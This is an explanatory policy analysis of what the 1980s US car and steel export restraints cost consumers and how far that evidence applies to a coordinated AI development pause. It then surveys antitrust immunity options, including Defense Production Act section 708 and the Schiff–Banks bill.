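The Japanese car limit of the 1980s raised car prices for American buyers, and much of the extra money went to the companies that had agreed to the limit. The steel limits raised prices far less, because steelmakers in other countries sold more. Economists have studied both cases closely, which makes them the best evidence available on what customers pay when rivals hold back together at a government's request. AI developers who paused together would be limiting something different, so only part of this evidence applies to them.

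### Who receives the extra money

Suppose Japanese carmakers would sell 2 million cars a year in the United States at $6,000 each, but a limit holds them to 1.68 million. Demand then exceeds supply, so the price rises, say to $6,800. (Only the limit is an actual figure; the others are illustrative.) The cars cost no more to build, so the extra $800 on each of the 1.68 million cars is profit, which comes to $1.344 billion a year. Economists call this a quota rent, the extra profit that goes to whoever is allowed to sell a good made scarce by a limit.

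Here the Japanese companies hold the right to export, so they collect the rent. If each car had earned them $500 before the limit, they would lose $160 million on the 320,000 cars they no longer sell and gain $1.344 billion on the rest. Companies that gain this way have a good reason to limit their exports voluntarily.

If the US government instead charged a tariff of $800 a car and the carmakers passed all of it on, buyers would again pay $6,800 and buy 1.68 million cars, but the Treasury would collect the $1.344 billion and could use it to cut other taxes. In both cases, 320,000 people who would have bought a car at $6,000 go without, which adds a loss of about $128 million if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

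*Tariffs, Global Value Chains, and the Incidence of Protection*, a 2026 study of the American car market, estimates the cost to consumers of tariffs on imported vehicles at about $14 billion and the gain to US-headquartered carmakers at about $1 billion.

In the 1980s, dealers kept some of the rent from the auto agreement, so not all of it went to Japan. *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (McElroy, Creamer and Workman, 1985), a study by International Trade Commission staff, gives the example of a Toyota Corolla on sale near Washington with a suggested price of $9,505. The dealer wanted $11,955 and described the other $2,450 as "preparation and added dealer profit".

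### Why limits on units favor costlier models

A limit on the number of cars counts cheap and expensive cars equally, which shifts sales toward expensive ones. If the limit adds $800 to the price of a $5,000 car and a $10,000 car, the price of the cheaper car rises 16 percent and that of the expensive one rises 8 percent. The expensive car then costs 1.86 times as much as the cheaper one instead of twice as much, so some buyers trade up. A 10 percent tariff would raise the prices to $5,500 and $11,000, and the expensive car would still cost twice as much.

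Sellers have their own reason to move upmarket. A company that can ship only a limited number of cars will ship the most profitable ones, and it can add a bigger engine or air conditioning without using more of its allowance.

*Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) tests how the limit affected quality by comparing Japanese cars, which were under it, with compact trucks from Japan, which had faced a 25 percent tariff since August 1980. Between 1979 and 1985 the imported cars improved substantially, while the change in the trucks was ambiguous. One would expect this pattern if limits on units raise quality and percentage tariffs do not.

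In *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, Feenstra (1993) estimated how much quality improvements were worth to buyers by comparing each Japanese car model's price with its features, such as weight, size, horsepower and transmission. Prices rose 49 percent from 1980 to 1985, and a quality index built from those features rose 25 percent, so better quality accounted for about half of the price increase.

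Buyers did not get full value for that half, because the limit made the cheaper cars relatively expensive and led many buyers to pay for features they would not otherwise have chosen. Feenstra estimated that the average car of 1985 carried $1,608 more quality than the average car of 1980, and that about $500 of this was waste. This waste was in addition to the rent that buyers paid to the Japanese companies.

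McElroy and colleagues found the same shift in sales. Subcompacts fell from 66.8 percent of the cars that Toyota, Nissan, Honda and Mazda sold in the United States in 1980 to 48.4 percent in 1984, and luxury and sports models rose from 12.3 to 18.2 percent. Cheaper gasoline after 1982 probably explains some of this, since Americans were buying larger domestic cars too.

### How a limit helps rivals avoid competing

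Jones (1989), in *Voluntary Export Restraint*, traced export restraints to the international cartels of the 1920s and 1930s. The economist Kala Krishna showed in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (1985; final journal version 1989) that a restraint can produce cartel-like prices even when the companies have no cartel. A facilitating practice makes it easier for rivals to keep prices up without agreeing to do so.

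Her model has one American company and one Japanese company, which sell competing products and each choose a price. The American company keeps its price down because some of its customers would switch to the Japanese product if it charged more. The Japanese company then promises to sell no more than it already does. This has no effect at current prices, but when the American company next raises its price, the customers who would have switched find no extra Japanese products to buy. They bid up the price of the Japanese products available, and some of them return to the American company. Because the American company now loses fewer sales when it raises its price, it charges more, and the Japanese company can do the same.

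Krishna's numerical example shows the size of the effect. Each company's sales equal 10, minus 1.5 times its own price, plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. Without a limit both companies charge 5, sell 7.5 units and earn 37.5. With the Japanese company limited to 7.5 units, working the example through gives these results:

- The Japanese company charges about 5.65 and earns about 38.9 on average.
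- The American company switches unpredictably between two prices, charging 7 a little under one time in five and about 5.22 otherwise. It earns about 40.8.
- The American company sells slightly less on average, about 7.45 units.

So both companies gain, customers pay for all of it, and the industry the limit was meant to protect may produce less and employ fewer people. Krishna compared the limit with a tariff that let in the same quantity of imports. As long as the limit is not too severe, the foreign company prefers it to the tariff, even if the government returns the tariff revenue. Richard Harris made a similar argument in his 1984 paper *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are "Voluntary"*.

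The American company in this model raises its price without an agreement with anyone. Section 1 would not apply, even though its customers pay more, much as they would under a cartel.

The argument holds only if there are few companies, they compete on price, and their products are substitutes. *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?*, a later extension of the model, shows that a limit at the free-trade level has no effect if the products are complements, which people buy to use together. With many sellers, a company that raised its price would lose customers to a seller the limit did not cover.

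### What the car limit did to prices

Japan raised its ceiling from 1.68 million cars a year to 1.85 million in April 1984 and 2.3 million in April 1985. Measuring the limit's effect on prices requires an estimate of what the cars would have cost without it, and economists have estimated this in very different ways.

McElroy and colleagues extended the past growth in Japan's share of the American market and concluded that, without the limit, the share would have reached about 28 percent in 1984 instead of 18.4 percent. On that basis, the limit kept out about a million cars that year, a cut of 34 percent. They then assumed that a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 2 percent, which implied that prices had risen 17 percent, or about $1,300 a car.

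Feenstra estimated the fixed dollar amount that the limit added to the price of every Japanese car, after allowing for the car's features, and used the trucks to separate this amount from the general rise in Japanese prices. Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, measured how Japanese wages, interest rates, steel prices and the value of the yen affected the prices of imported Japanese cars from 1976 to 1980. He used that relationship to predict prices for later years and attributed the difference between actual and predicted prices to the limit.

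The most elaborate study is *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* by Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), published in final form in 1999. They modelled how buyers choose among cars and how carmakers set prices, using 2,217 observations of car models sold between 1971 and 1990. They then asked what tax on each Japanese car would have led to the prices buyers actually paid. Rysman's lecture slides, *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (2009), reproduce their main results.

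The table gives each study's estimate of how much the limit added to the price of a Japanese car.

| Year | McElroy and colleagues | Feenstra | Crandall | Berry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $185 | $434 | $291 | about zero |
| 1982 | $359 | $707 | $352 | about zero |
| 1983 | $831 | $1,085 | $1,703 | about zero |
| 1984 | $1,338 | $1,096 | $2,391 | $403 |
| 1985 | no estimate | $256 | no estimate | $361 |

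Berry and colleagues could not rule out that the limit had no effect before 1986, because the margins of error on their 1984 and 1985 figures are too wide. Feenstra's 1985 figure has the same problem. Pinelopi Goldberg, who also modelled car buyers' choices, found that the limit raised average prices in 1983 and 1984. *Imports and the Location of Vehicle Production within the United States* (Riker, 2024) reports that she also found that it moved buyers towards used cars and towards large and luxury new cars.

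Much of the disagreement is over how to account for the dollar, which rose sharply in the early 1980s. A Japanese car whose cost in yen stayed the same should have become cheaper in dollars. Crandall's method allows for this, so he counts a price that failed to fall as an effect of the limit. He gives this as one reason his estimates are higher than others. Berry and colleagues found, to their surprise, that exchange rates hardly affected carmakers' costs, so in their model the strong dollar would not have made cars much cheaper.

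The Commission staff's estimate depends heavily on its assumption about how buyers respond to price. If a 1 percent rise in price had cut sales by 4 percent instead of 2, the same method would give an increase of about $730 in 1984.

The studies also disagree about when the limit was binding, meaning that it held sales below what they would otherwise have been. In the first year the Japanese companies shipped 813 cars more than their allowance of 1,832,500 (including utility vehicles and Puerto Rico). Berry and colleagues doubted that this proved the companies wanted to ship more. The American market was in recession, with a prime interest rate of almost 19 percent in 1981. Companies could store unsold cars for a better year, and because each company's share depended loosely on its past sales, they had reason to fill their allowances even when demand was weak.

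Their results for the later years are harder to accept. They found the largest effects, between $1,063 and $1,558 a car, from 1987 to 1990. But imports were about 129,000 below the limit in 1987 and 594,000 below it in 1990, and a limit above actual imports should not raise prices by much. The yen had risen steeply by then, and their model barely accounts for exchange rates, so the effects they attributed to the limit may have come from the yen. Crandall, writing in 1987, thought that the yen, a stagnant market and new Japanese factories in the United States had already made the limit largely irrelevant.

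The evidence is best for 1983 and 1984, when the economy had recovered and the dollar was strong. The other studies all find a clear effect in those years, and around $1,000 a car is a reasonable estimate from them for 1984.

### Who paid and who gained

American carmakers raised their prices too. McElroy and colleagues put the increase at $78 a car in 1981 and $659 in 1984, and Crandall put it at $750 to $1,000 in 1984 and 1985. Because Americans bought about four domestic cars for every Japanese one in 1984, the domestic increases made up most of the total cost. The Commission staff estimated that the limit cost American consumers $15.7 billion from 1981 to 1984, including $8.5 billion in 1984.

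In return, they estimated, the limit added 44,100 jobs in the car industry in 1984. That was about $193,000 per job, while the industry's average wage was $15.33 an hour, or about $32,000 a year. They also warned that the limit had probably strengthened the dollar and so reduced employment in other industries. In *VERs Under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, de Melo and Tarr put the cost of the limit at about $10 billion, using a standard model of the economy.

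Even the gain in jobs is doubtful. The Commission staff assumed that some buyers who could not get a Japanese car bought an American one, and so concluded that the limit raised domestic sales by 618,000 cars in 1984. But Crandall cites work by Clifford Winston and others at the Brookings Institution that found American carmakers used the limit to charge more, and that their output in 1983 and 1984 was 3 to 4 percent lower than it would have been without the limit. This fits Krishna's argument, and Crandall agreed that the limit had helped a concentrated industry hold back output. He thought prices would probably have risen far less if the American companies had competed harder with one another.

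In Rysman's summary of simulations by Berry and colleagues, consumers lost $13 billion and profits rose by $10 billion, for a net loss of $3 billion. (His slides label these figures as millions, but he must mean billions, since a $1,000 tax on 2 million cars comes to $2 billion.) The margin of error on the net loss is $7.5 billion, so the country as a whole may have broken even, though consumers did not. Riker attributes the net loss to the missing tariff revenue, since a tariff would have given the government money to offset buyers' losses.

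### What the industry did with the time

American carmakers were supposed to use the limit to become competitive. Crandall estimated that it added $6 billion to $8 billion to their cash flow, or 33 to 45 percent of the total for 1984 and 1985.

He found little sign that this made them better at building cars. Productivity rose quickly after 1980, but no faster than expected from the economic recovery and the long-run trend. Ford and Chrysler closed about 20 percent of the reliability gap with Japanese cars, and General Motors made no significant progress. Autoworkers kept wages about 55 percent above the manufacturing average, a higher premium than in the late 1970s, and Ford and General Motors had to give back many of the concessions workers had made in the recession. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a 1985 newspaper report that General Motors spent $2.5 billion on a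 computer services company and planned to spend $450 million on its new small car, the Saturn.

The factories that Japanese companies built in the United States are a better argument for the limit. American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* credits the limit with creating a car industry in the American South. Crandall accepted that several companies had opened plants two to four years earlier than they otherwise would have, and he thought this might prove the most lasting benefit. He doubted that it was worth more than a fraction of the $10 billion to $15 billion that consumers had lost by 1985. The benefit also came from new competition, which the limit was supposed to hold off.

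### Why the steel limits did less

The first steel limits, which ran from 1969 to 1974, restricted imports of most products only in 1971 and 1972. Crandall's earlier research found that they raised American steel prices by 1.2 to 3.5 percent in those two years. By 1973 exporters did not want to ship more, because European export prices were about $70 a ton above American ones.

Foreign steel companies shifted to higher-quality products, as the carmakers later did. Boorstein and Feenstra (1987) found in *Quality Upgrading and its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74* that the quality of imported steel rose 7.4 percent over the period, mostly in the first year. A producer limited to a fixed tonnage earns more by shipping expensive grades. The resulting loss to buyers was about 1 percent of spending on imported steel, which was at least as large as the loss from importing less steel but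 smaller than the rents that went to the foreign producers.

In 1978 the government instead set a minimum price for imported steel, based on Japanese costs. Crandall estimated that it raised American producers' prices by about 1 percent in 1979. In 1982 the European Community agreed to limit its steel exports to the United States, and wider agreements in 1984 were meant to hold finished steel imports to 18.5 percent of the American market. Imports of all steel made up 26.4 percent of the market in 1984 and still made up 23.1 percent in 1986. Crandall attributed the 1984 peak to exporters who rushed steel into the country before the limits began because they expected officials to base quotas on recent sales.

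Buyers can get around limits on steel imports because so many countries make steel. Crandall counted more than 20 major exporters, and perhaps 20 or 30 others that could increase their shipments when officials restrained the rest. A limit on Europe and Japan would bring in more steel from Brazil, Taiwan or Canada. Some steel arrived from countries that had no steel mills, which suggests that traders were sending it through them. American manufacturers' customers could also avoid expensive American steel by importing finished machinery. Buyers of small cars had no such alternatives in the 1980s, since nobody outside Japan made close substitutes in large numbers.

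*Trade Protection and Industrial Revitalization*, a study of the 1980s, reports that the American steel industry could not recover completely under these limits, even after becoming much more efficient relative to foreign producers. Crandall thought that protection in the 1970s had done harm by encouraging companies to modernize big mills that could never be profitable. Of the five companies that had invested most heavily relative to their size from 1975 to 1981, four had begun bankruptcy proceedings by 1987. Meanwhile, small American mills, which the limits did not cover, had newer technology and lower costs. They raised their capacity from 10 million to 25 million tons and took business from the companies that had asked for protection.

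### How far the comparison with AI goes

No economist has measured what an AI pause does to customers, so everything below is inference from steel and cars.

The market for the most capable AI models looks more like the one for cars, with only a handful of sellers. If those companies all delayed their next models, each could keep its current prices for longer without fear that a rival would launch something better. The extra profit would be a kind of quota rent, and it would go to the companies that paused. A government that only asks for a pause would collect none of it. A tax on very large training runs, the equivalent of a tariff, would slow developers down and leave the money with the public. However, it could not stop a particular dangerous model, because a rich enough company would pay the tax and carry on.

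A pause would resemble the car agreement only until companies outside it caught up. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, customers would have nowhere else to go for a few weeks. After six months they might have several alternatives, and the pause would work more like the steel limits, with outsiders filling the gap and the restrained companies losing business. That would reduce both the harm to customers and the effect of the pause. Developers might also move the restricted work to another country, as Japanese carmakers moved assembly to Ohio and Tennessee.

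Companies that cannot compete in one way usually find another. If developers agreed not to release models above some level of capability, they would probably put more effort into whatever the agreement left out, such as better software around existing models, or more powerful models that only their own staff could use. Internal use would be a serious gap in any pause meant to reduce danger. The steel exporters' rush in 1984 suggests that an expected pause would also give each developer a reason to release its next model early, perhaps with less testing, especially if the rules will treat models already on sale more leniently.

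The car agreement differed from a delay mainly in that it limited how many cars a company could sell. Krishna's argument relies on that limit, because customers who want to switch find nothing left to buy. A developer that postpones its next model can still sell the current one to anyone who wants it, as long as it has enough computing power, so customers could still leave a company that raised its subscription price for a rival. A delay should therefore weaken competition over quality much more than competition over price. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege a loss of this kind.

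Limits on access are closer to quotas. If officials capped the number of customers at several developers simultaneously, much as they limited access to GPT-5.6, each developer would know that its rivals had no room for customers who wanted to switch, and Krishna's argument would apply almost unchanged. The cryptography pause is least like a quota because developers do not sell that research. Stopping it delays discoveries but creates no rent and pushes nobody towards a more expensive product.

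Officials could count imported steel and cars at a port, but AI research passes through no similar checkpoint. The steel and car limits also restrained foreign companies for the benefit of domestic ones, while a pause among the leading American developers would restrain and protect the same firms. Each would lose some business by holding back and gain some because the others held back too. A pause would therefore look more like an ordinary cartel than the trade agreements did, and less like help for a struggling industry.

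All these studies compare what buyers lost with what companies, workers and governments gained. That is a fairly complete account for cars, since the limit was not meant to protect anyone outside the market. An AI pause might be meant to do so, for example by giving banks and hospitals time to replace a weak cipher before criminals could break it. The trade studies don't count such gains, so they cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. They are better evidence on what customers might lose and on whether companies would gain nothing from a pause, as they claim.

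## Immunity granted by Congress

Congress can make an agreement among competitors lawful, which neither the NSA nor the President can do alone. It has done so for farm cooperatives, insurers and ocean shipping lines, and, in section 607 of the Trade Act, for foreign steelmakers after their limits had ended. Courts interpret such exemptions narrowly. In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an exemption for the "business of insurance" did not cover an insurer's contracts with pharmacies over drug prices.

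Congress usually attaches conditions to antitrust immunity, such as advance notice, official approval, supervision or an end date. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires all four, and it may already be broad enough to cover some AI pauses. The main 2026 bill to exempt AI developers requires only one of the four, advance notice.

### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could steer industry towards military needs. Section 708 lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" for the national defense. Congress added most of the present safeguards in 1975. Much of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 has no expiry date. An agreement goes through these steps:

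1. **Finding.** The President finds that conditions exist that may pose a "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can delegate this power, but only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. **Permission to talk.** The official in charge consults the Attorney General and the FTC chair at least ten days before approaching the companies, and the Attorney General must approve the talks.
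3. **Drafting.** The companies write the agreement at meetings that a federal official chairs and that delegates of the Attorney General and the FTC chair attend. The official gives the public at least seven days' notice, outsiders may submit their views, and somebody keeps a verbatim transcript. The official can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets.
4. **Approval.** The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, must also publish a finding that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none.
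5. **Plans of action.** The companies set out the details in separate plans, which need the same approval.
6. **Monitoring.** The Attorney General and the FTC chair watch how the companies carry out the agreement. Officials can change it or end it early, and companies then lose the protection for anything they do afterwards.
7. **Expiry.** The agreement ends after five years unless officials repeat the certification and the finding.

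A company that follows these rules has a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including suits for treble damages, under federal law and similar state laws. It must prove that its conduct fell within the approved agreement. The President or his delegate must also have "actively supervised" the agreement, much as a state must under the *Midcal* test. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Section 708 also offers a defense to some claims for breach of contract, which could help a developer that had promised a business customer a new model by a certain date.

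### Ships, masks and uranium

Since 1997, shipping lines have used a section 708 agreement to plan with the Defense Department how they would carry military cargo in a war. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored one for medical supplies, so that manufacturers and distributors of masks, drugs and ventilators could decide together who would supply which hospitals. The first meeting was in May, and the agreement took effect in August. The first detailed plan, for protective equipment, followed in December, nine months after the emergency began.

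In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14302, which directed the Secretary of Energy to use section 708 to seek voluntary agreements among nuclear companies, including agreements to buy enriched uranium together. The Energy Department set up a consortium that August. American reactors had relied partly on Russian enrichment, and no single buyer wanted enough fuel to justify a new plant in the United States. Competitors that buy together normally take some antitrust risk, which the consortium's agreement is meant to remove.

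All three agreements aim to make more of something available, and the main reason to doubt that an AI pause fits is that it would do the opposite.

### Whether a pause could qualify

The finding would be the easiest step for the cryptography pause. The Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and a weakness in a cipher that banks and power companies rely on clearly threatens that infrastructure. A 2012 executive order gives heads of departments the power to begin the process, so the Secretary of Defense could begin it but the NSA's director could not.

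Although the Act's title and recent uses concern production, the text of section 708 requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defense, and officials once read it to allow restraint. In March 1951 the Federal Reserve used section 708 to set up the Voluntary Credit Restraint Program, under which banks, insurers and investment houses agreed to refuse loans that did not serve defense or other essential needs. Committees of lenders advised on doubtful cases. The program was an officially approved restriction on output, meant to slow inflation. The Federal Reserve suspended it in May 1952, and Congress then withdrew the authority for such credit agreements.

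The precedent is useful but old. Congress has since rewritten section 708, and the original Act pursued economic stability as well as defense. Even so, a court would probably defer to a President who found that a pause in code-breaking research helped national defense.

The Attorney General's finding would be harder to make. Three developers reportedly stopped when the NSA asked them to, so a critic would say that the government can achieve its purpose without an agreement. Officials could answer that separate pauses are fragile, since each developer may resume as soon as it suspects that another has. That answer would be much stronger if one of them did resume.

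For a general slowdown, officials would have to find that faster AI progress threatens national defense, but the administration's stated view is that American leadership in AI is part of national defense. The procedure would also be slow by the industry's standards, since even the pandemic agreement took about three months.

Section 708 also does not protect a pause that companies began before the President started the process. If section 708 covers a cryptography pause, a plaintiff could argue that developers who agreed among themselves to stop at the NSA's request ignored a procedure Congress provided, as the oil companies did in *Socony-Vacuum*.

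### Two narrower laws

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces a joint venture's potential antitrust liability but does not make it immune. The Act guarantees review under the rule of reason. It also limits private plaintiffs to their actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, if the members notify the Attorney General and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. Customers who proved a loss of $100 million would then collect about $100 million instead of $300 million.

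The law's definition of a joint venture mostly excludes promises about members' own research. It makes an exception for promises reasonably required to keep members from misusing what the venture produces. Developers could perhaps rely on this exception for a promise not to train new models on the findings of a joint study, but not for a general limit on training.

Companies that write standards also get less protection. A standards organization can limit the damages it owes, but a participating company with a commercial interest in the result cannot. This matters for any release threshold that developers write together.

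Congress granted real immunity, for a much smaller set of acts, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they share signs of a cyberattack or help one another stop it. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning", which clearly includes release dates.

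The 2015 law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and extended it in early 2026, but only until 30 September 2026. Information that companies shared before an expiry keeps its protection, while protection for anything shared since 30 September 2026 depends on another renewal.

### The request for a waiver

The "narrow waiver" for safety conversations that Amodei requested in September 2026 would not cover the coordinated limits in his own plan. "Waiver" also suggests a permission that an official can issue, and section 708 is the closest equivalent in current law.

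When Altman declined to wait for Congress, he added that pacing AI was different from stopping it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If OpenAI made those decisions alone, it needed nobody's permission. But Altman's remark gives no legal protection to OpenAI's earlier work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

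The first public response from a senior antitrust official was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said on 15 September that companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He named no company, said that he was giving his personal opinion, and noted that the President would set AI policy. He was troubled that companies were asking for both an exemption and new regulation. Amodei had asked for regulation in June, when he called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*).

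President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" in September. Lau and colleagues report that on 19 September he promised his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed the White House Accord, which relies on the companies to police themselves.

The administration's objection became more specific after companies took their request to federal regulators as well as Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had described his own request differently. An administration official called the companies' request "moat-digging", which means building barriers that protect established companies from newcomers.

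That charge applies better to regulation than to a private pause. A licensing rule costs a small developer proportionately more than a large one. A pause that binds only its signatories would help outsiders, as the steel limits did. It would protect the largest developers only if they or the government made their challengers join.

The official reactions also make a section 708 agreement on the general pace of AI development unlikely, since the President has to start one. But the cryptography request shows that the same administration favors restraint when its own officials choose the subject.

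### The Schiff and Banks bill

Members of Congress began working on an exemption before Amodei's essay. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta drafted in June, would have exempted companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate delays in AI development. The companies would have had to notify the Attorney General and the FTC, and either could have ended the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

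On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a revised version, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Latta and Representative George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day. The new text covers agreements to delay as well as exchanges of information about them, and it leaves out the FTC. Given Ferguson's speech, a company probably would not regret that omission unless it shared his view of the agency's role.

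The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against distillation, in which a rival queries a model many thousands of times and trains a copy on the answers. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, describes the bill as a response to Chinese espionage. According to the summary sheet from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share threat information and assistance. The sheet mentions "coordinated action" only among the safeguards. Capitol Releases carried a Google executive's statement of support, which mentions threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks.

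The bill's text goes much further and covers pace. Two or more companies could agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. They would have to do so for the exclusive purpose of reducing one of six listed risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
- substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
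- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates any of those dangers;
- unauthorized access that creates them or that serves one of the four countries.

A pause in code-breaking research would probably fall under the second risk, and the general slowdown that Amodei wants under the fourth or fifth.

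| | Section 708 | Research and Production Act | 2015 cybersecurity law | Schiff and Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a joint delay | Possibly, for national defense | Only as a small part of joint research | No | Yes |
| Role of officials | Start, approve and supervise | Receive notice | None required | Receive notice |
| Protection | Complete defense | Actual damages only | Immunity | Complete defense |
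| End date | Five years, renewable | None | Needs repeated renewal | None |

To use the exemption, companies would send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction before they began. They would not need to wait for a reply or get approval. Of the four degrees of government involvement, the bill would require only that the government know about the restraint. Congress would have decided in advance to accept the companies' own judgment, subject to a later lawsuit.

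In that lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action served another purpose. This could be hard to prove, because a pause can also be profitable. Plaintiffs would search a developer's files for evidence that anyone had noticed this, and would again quote Amodei's remark about commercial advantage. If a court found that commercial motives were more than a minor part of the decision, the companies would have no exemption, and they would already have given the government a written description of their agreement.

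Once a delay qualified, however, the Attorney General could stop it only by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Harm to customers would not be enough. The bill would also keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn that the delay was joint. Section 708, by contrast, requires public notice of the meetings and a published finding.

The list of forbidden conduct has a gap too. The summary sheet says that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, but the U.S. Senate text applies that list only to the exchange of information and assistance, not to agreements to delay. A court might still hold that companies that divided up markets had not acted exclusively for security, but customers would have to rely on that argument. The list also omits the 2015 law's bar on sharing plans for future competition, which is understandable because developers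 can hardly coordinate a delay without telling one another their plans.

The exemption would extend to most state antitrust law, because the bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 law. It would not protect anyone in Europe. Since 2004, companies there have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for an exception, although the European Commission can give informal guidance. The Next Web was therefore nearly right to say that European companies have nobody to ask for a waiver.

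The bill has not advanced on its own. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which tracks the House version, lists no action after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day of introduction. Senators also tried to use the annual defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in 2026, but that by September the effort had become part of a much larger fight over AI safety.

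Another bipartisan bill, from October, deals only with threats. It would direct the government's standards agency to write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defense (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### The case for an exemption

The most developed argument for the bill is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by lawyers who advised the sponsors through the Law Reform Institute. They argue that some useful steps work only if several developers take them together. A developer can slow distillation by first releasing a model only to trusted partners, but this achieves little if a rival sells a comparable model to anyone. Likewise, a developer that alone gives the government more than 30 days to examine a model loses time to its competitors.

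They also have evidence that legal caution is already doing harm. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. He said the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, partly because of distillation.

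This evidence supports an exemption for sharing information more strongly than one for delays. Antitrust law probably already allows most exchanges about attackers' accounts and methods, so an exemption for them would mainly reassure cautious lawyers. An agreement to delay may be unlawful per se, so exempting it would change the law. The Just Security article presents the two exemptions as a single remedy for a collective-action problem, but a reader could accept the exemption for sharing information and reject the one for delays.

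Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, since the companies asking for the exemption would benefit from it, but it does not show that the coordination problem isn't real. A company can want a pause because it is profitable and also be right that a pause would be safer. The possibility of mixed motives is a good reason for Congress to have someone other than the companies approve the terms, as section 708 does.

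### The case for guidance only

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists about competitors who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress would probably write a poor exemption, and a third preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it when technology changes.

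Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room under existing law than the debate over a waiver implies. The Justice Department can already issue business review letters, and the FTC can issue advisory opinions. The agencies could also include AI safety in the collaboration guidelines they are considering.

These letters take months, as Just Security points out, but the two agencies can choose to answer faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, and the Justice Department cleared a group of medical distributors in early April. One of the Chamber's contributors asked for this kind of speed.

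Even if the agencies issue guidance quickly, it states only what federal enforcers intend and does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies still hesitated until Congress passed the 2015 law 20 months later.

Guidance could therefore help a good deal with sharing information about threats and tests, where the law is already fairly favorable, but it could do little for an agreed delay. As one of the Chamber's contributors noted, National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) arguably prevents an agency or court from weighing safety against lost competition, so the law may not allow an agency to promise to weigh them.

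### The case for binding regulation

A binding rule on testing or delay would avoid the antitrust problem altogether. One of the Chamber's contributors favored this approach, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reaches the same conclusion from Amodei's own argument. If commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, he reasons, a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public should not set the race's terms. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter on the essay, he adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei would partly agree, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer.

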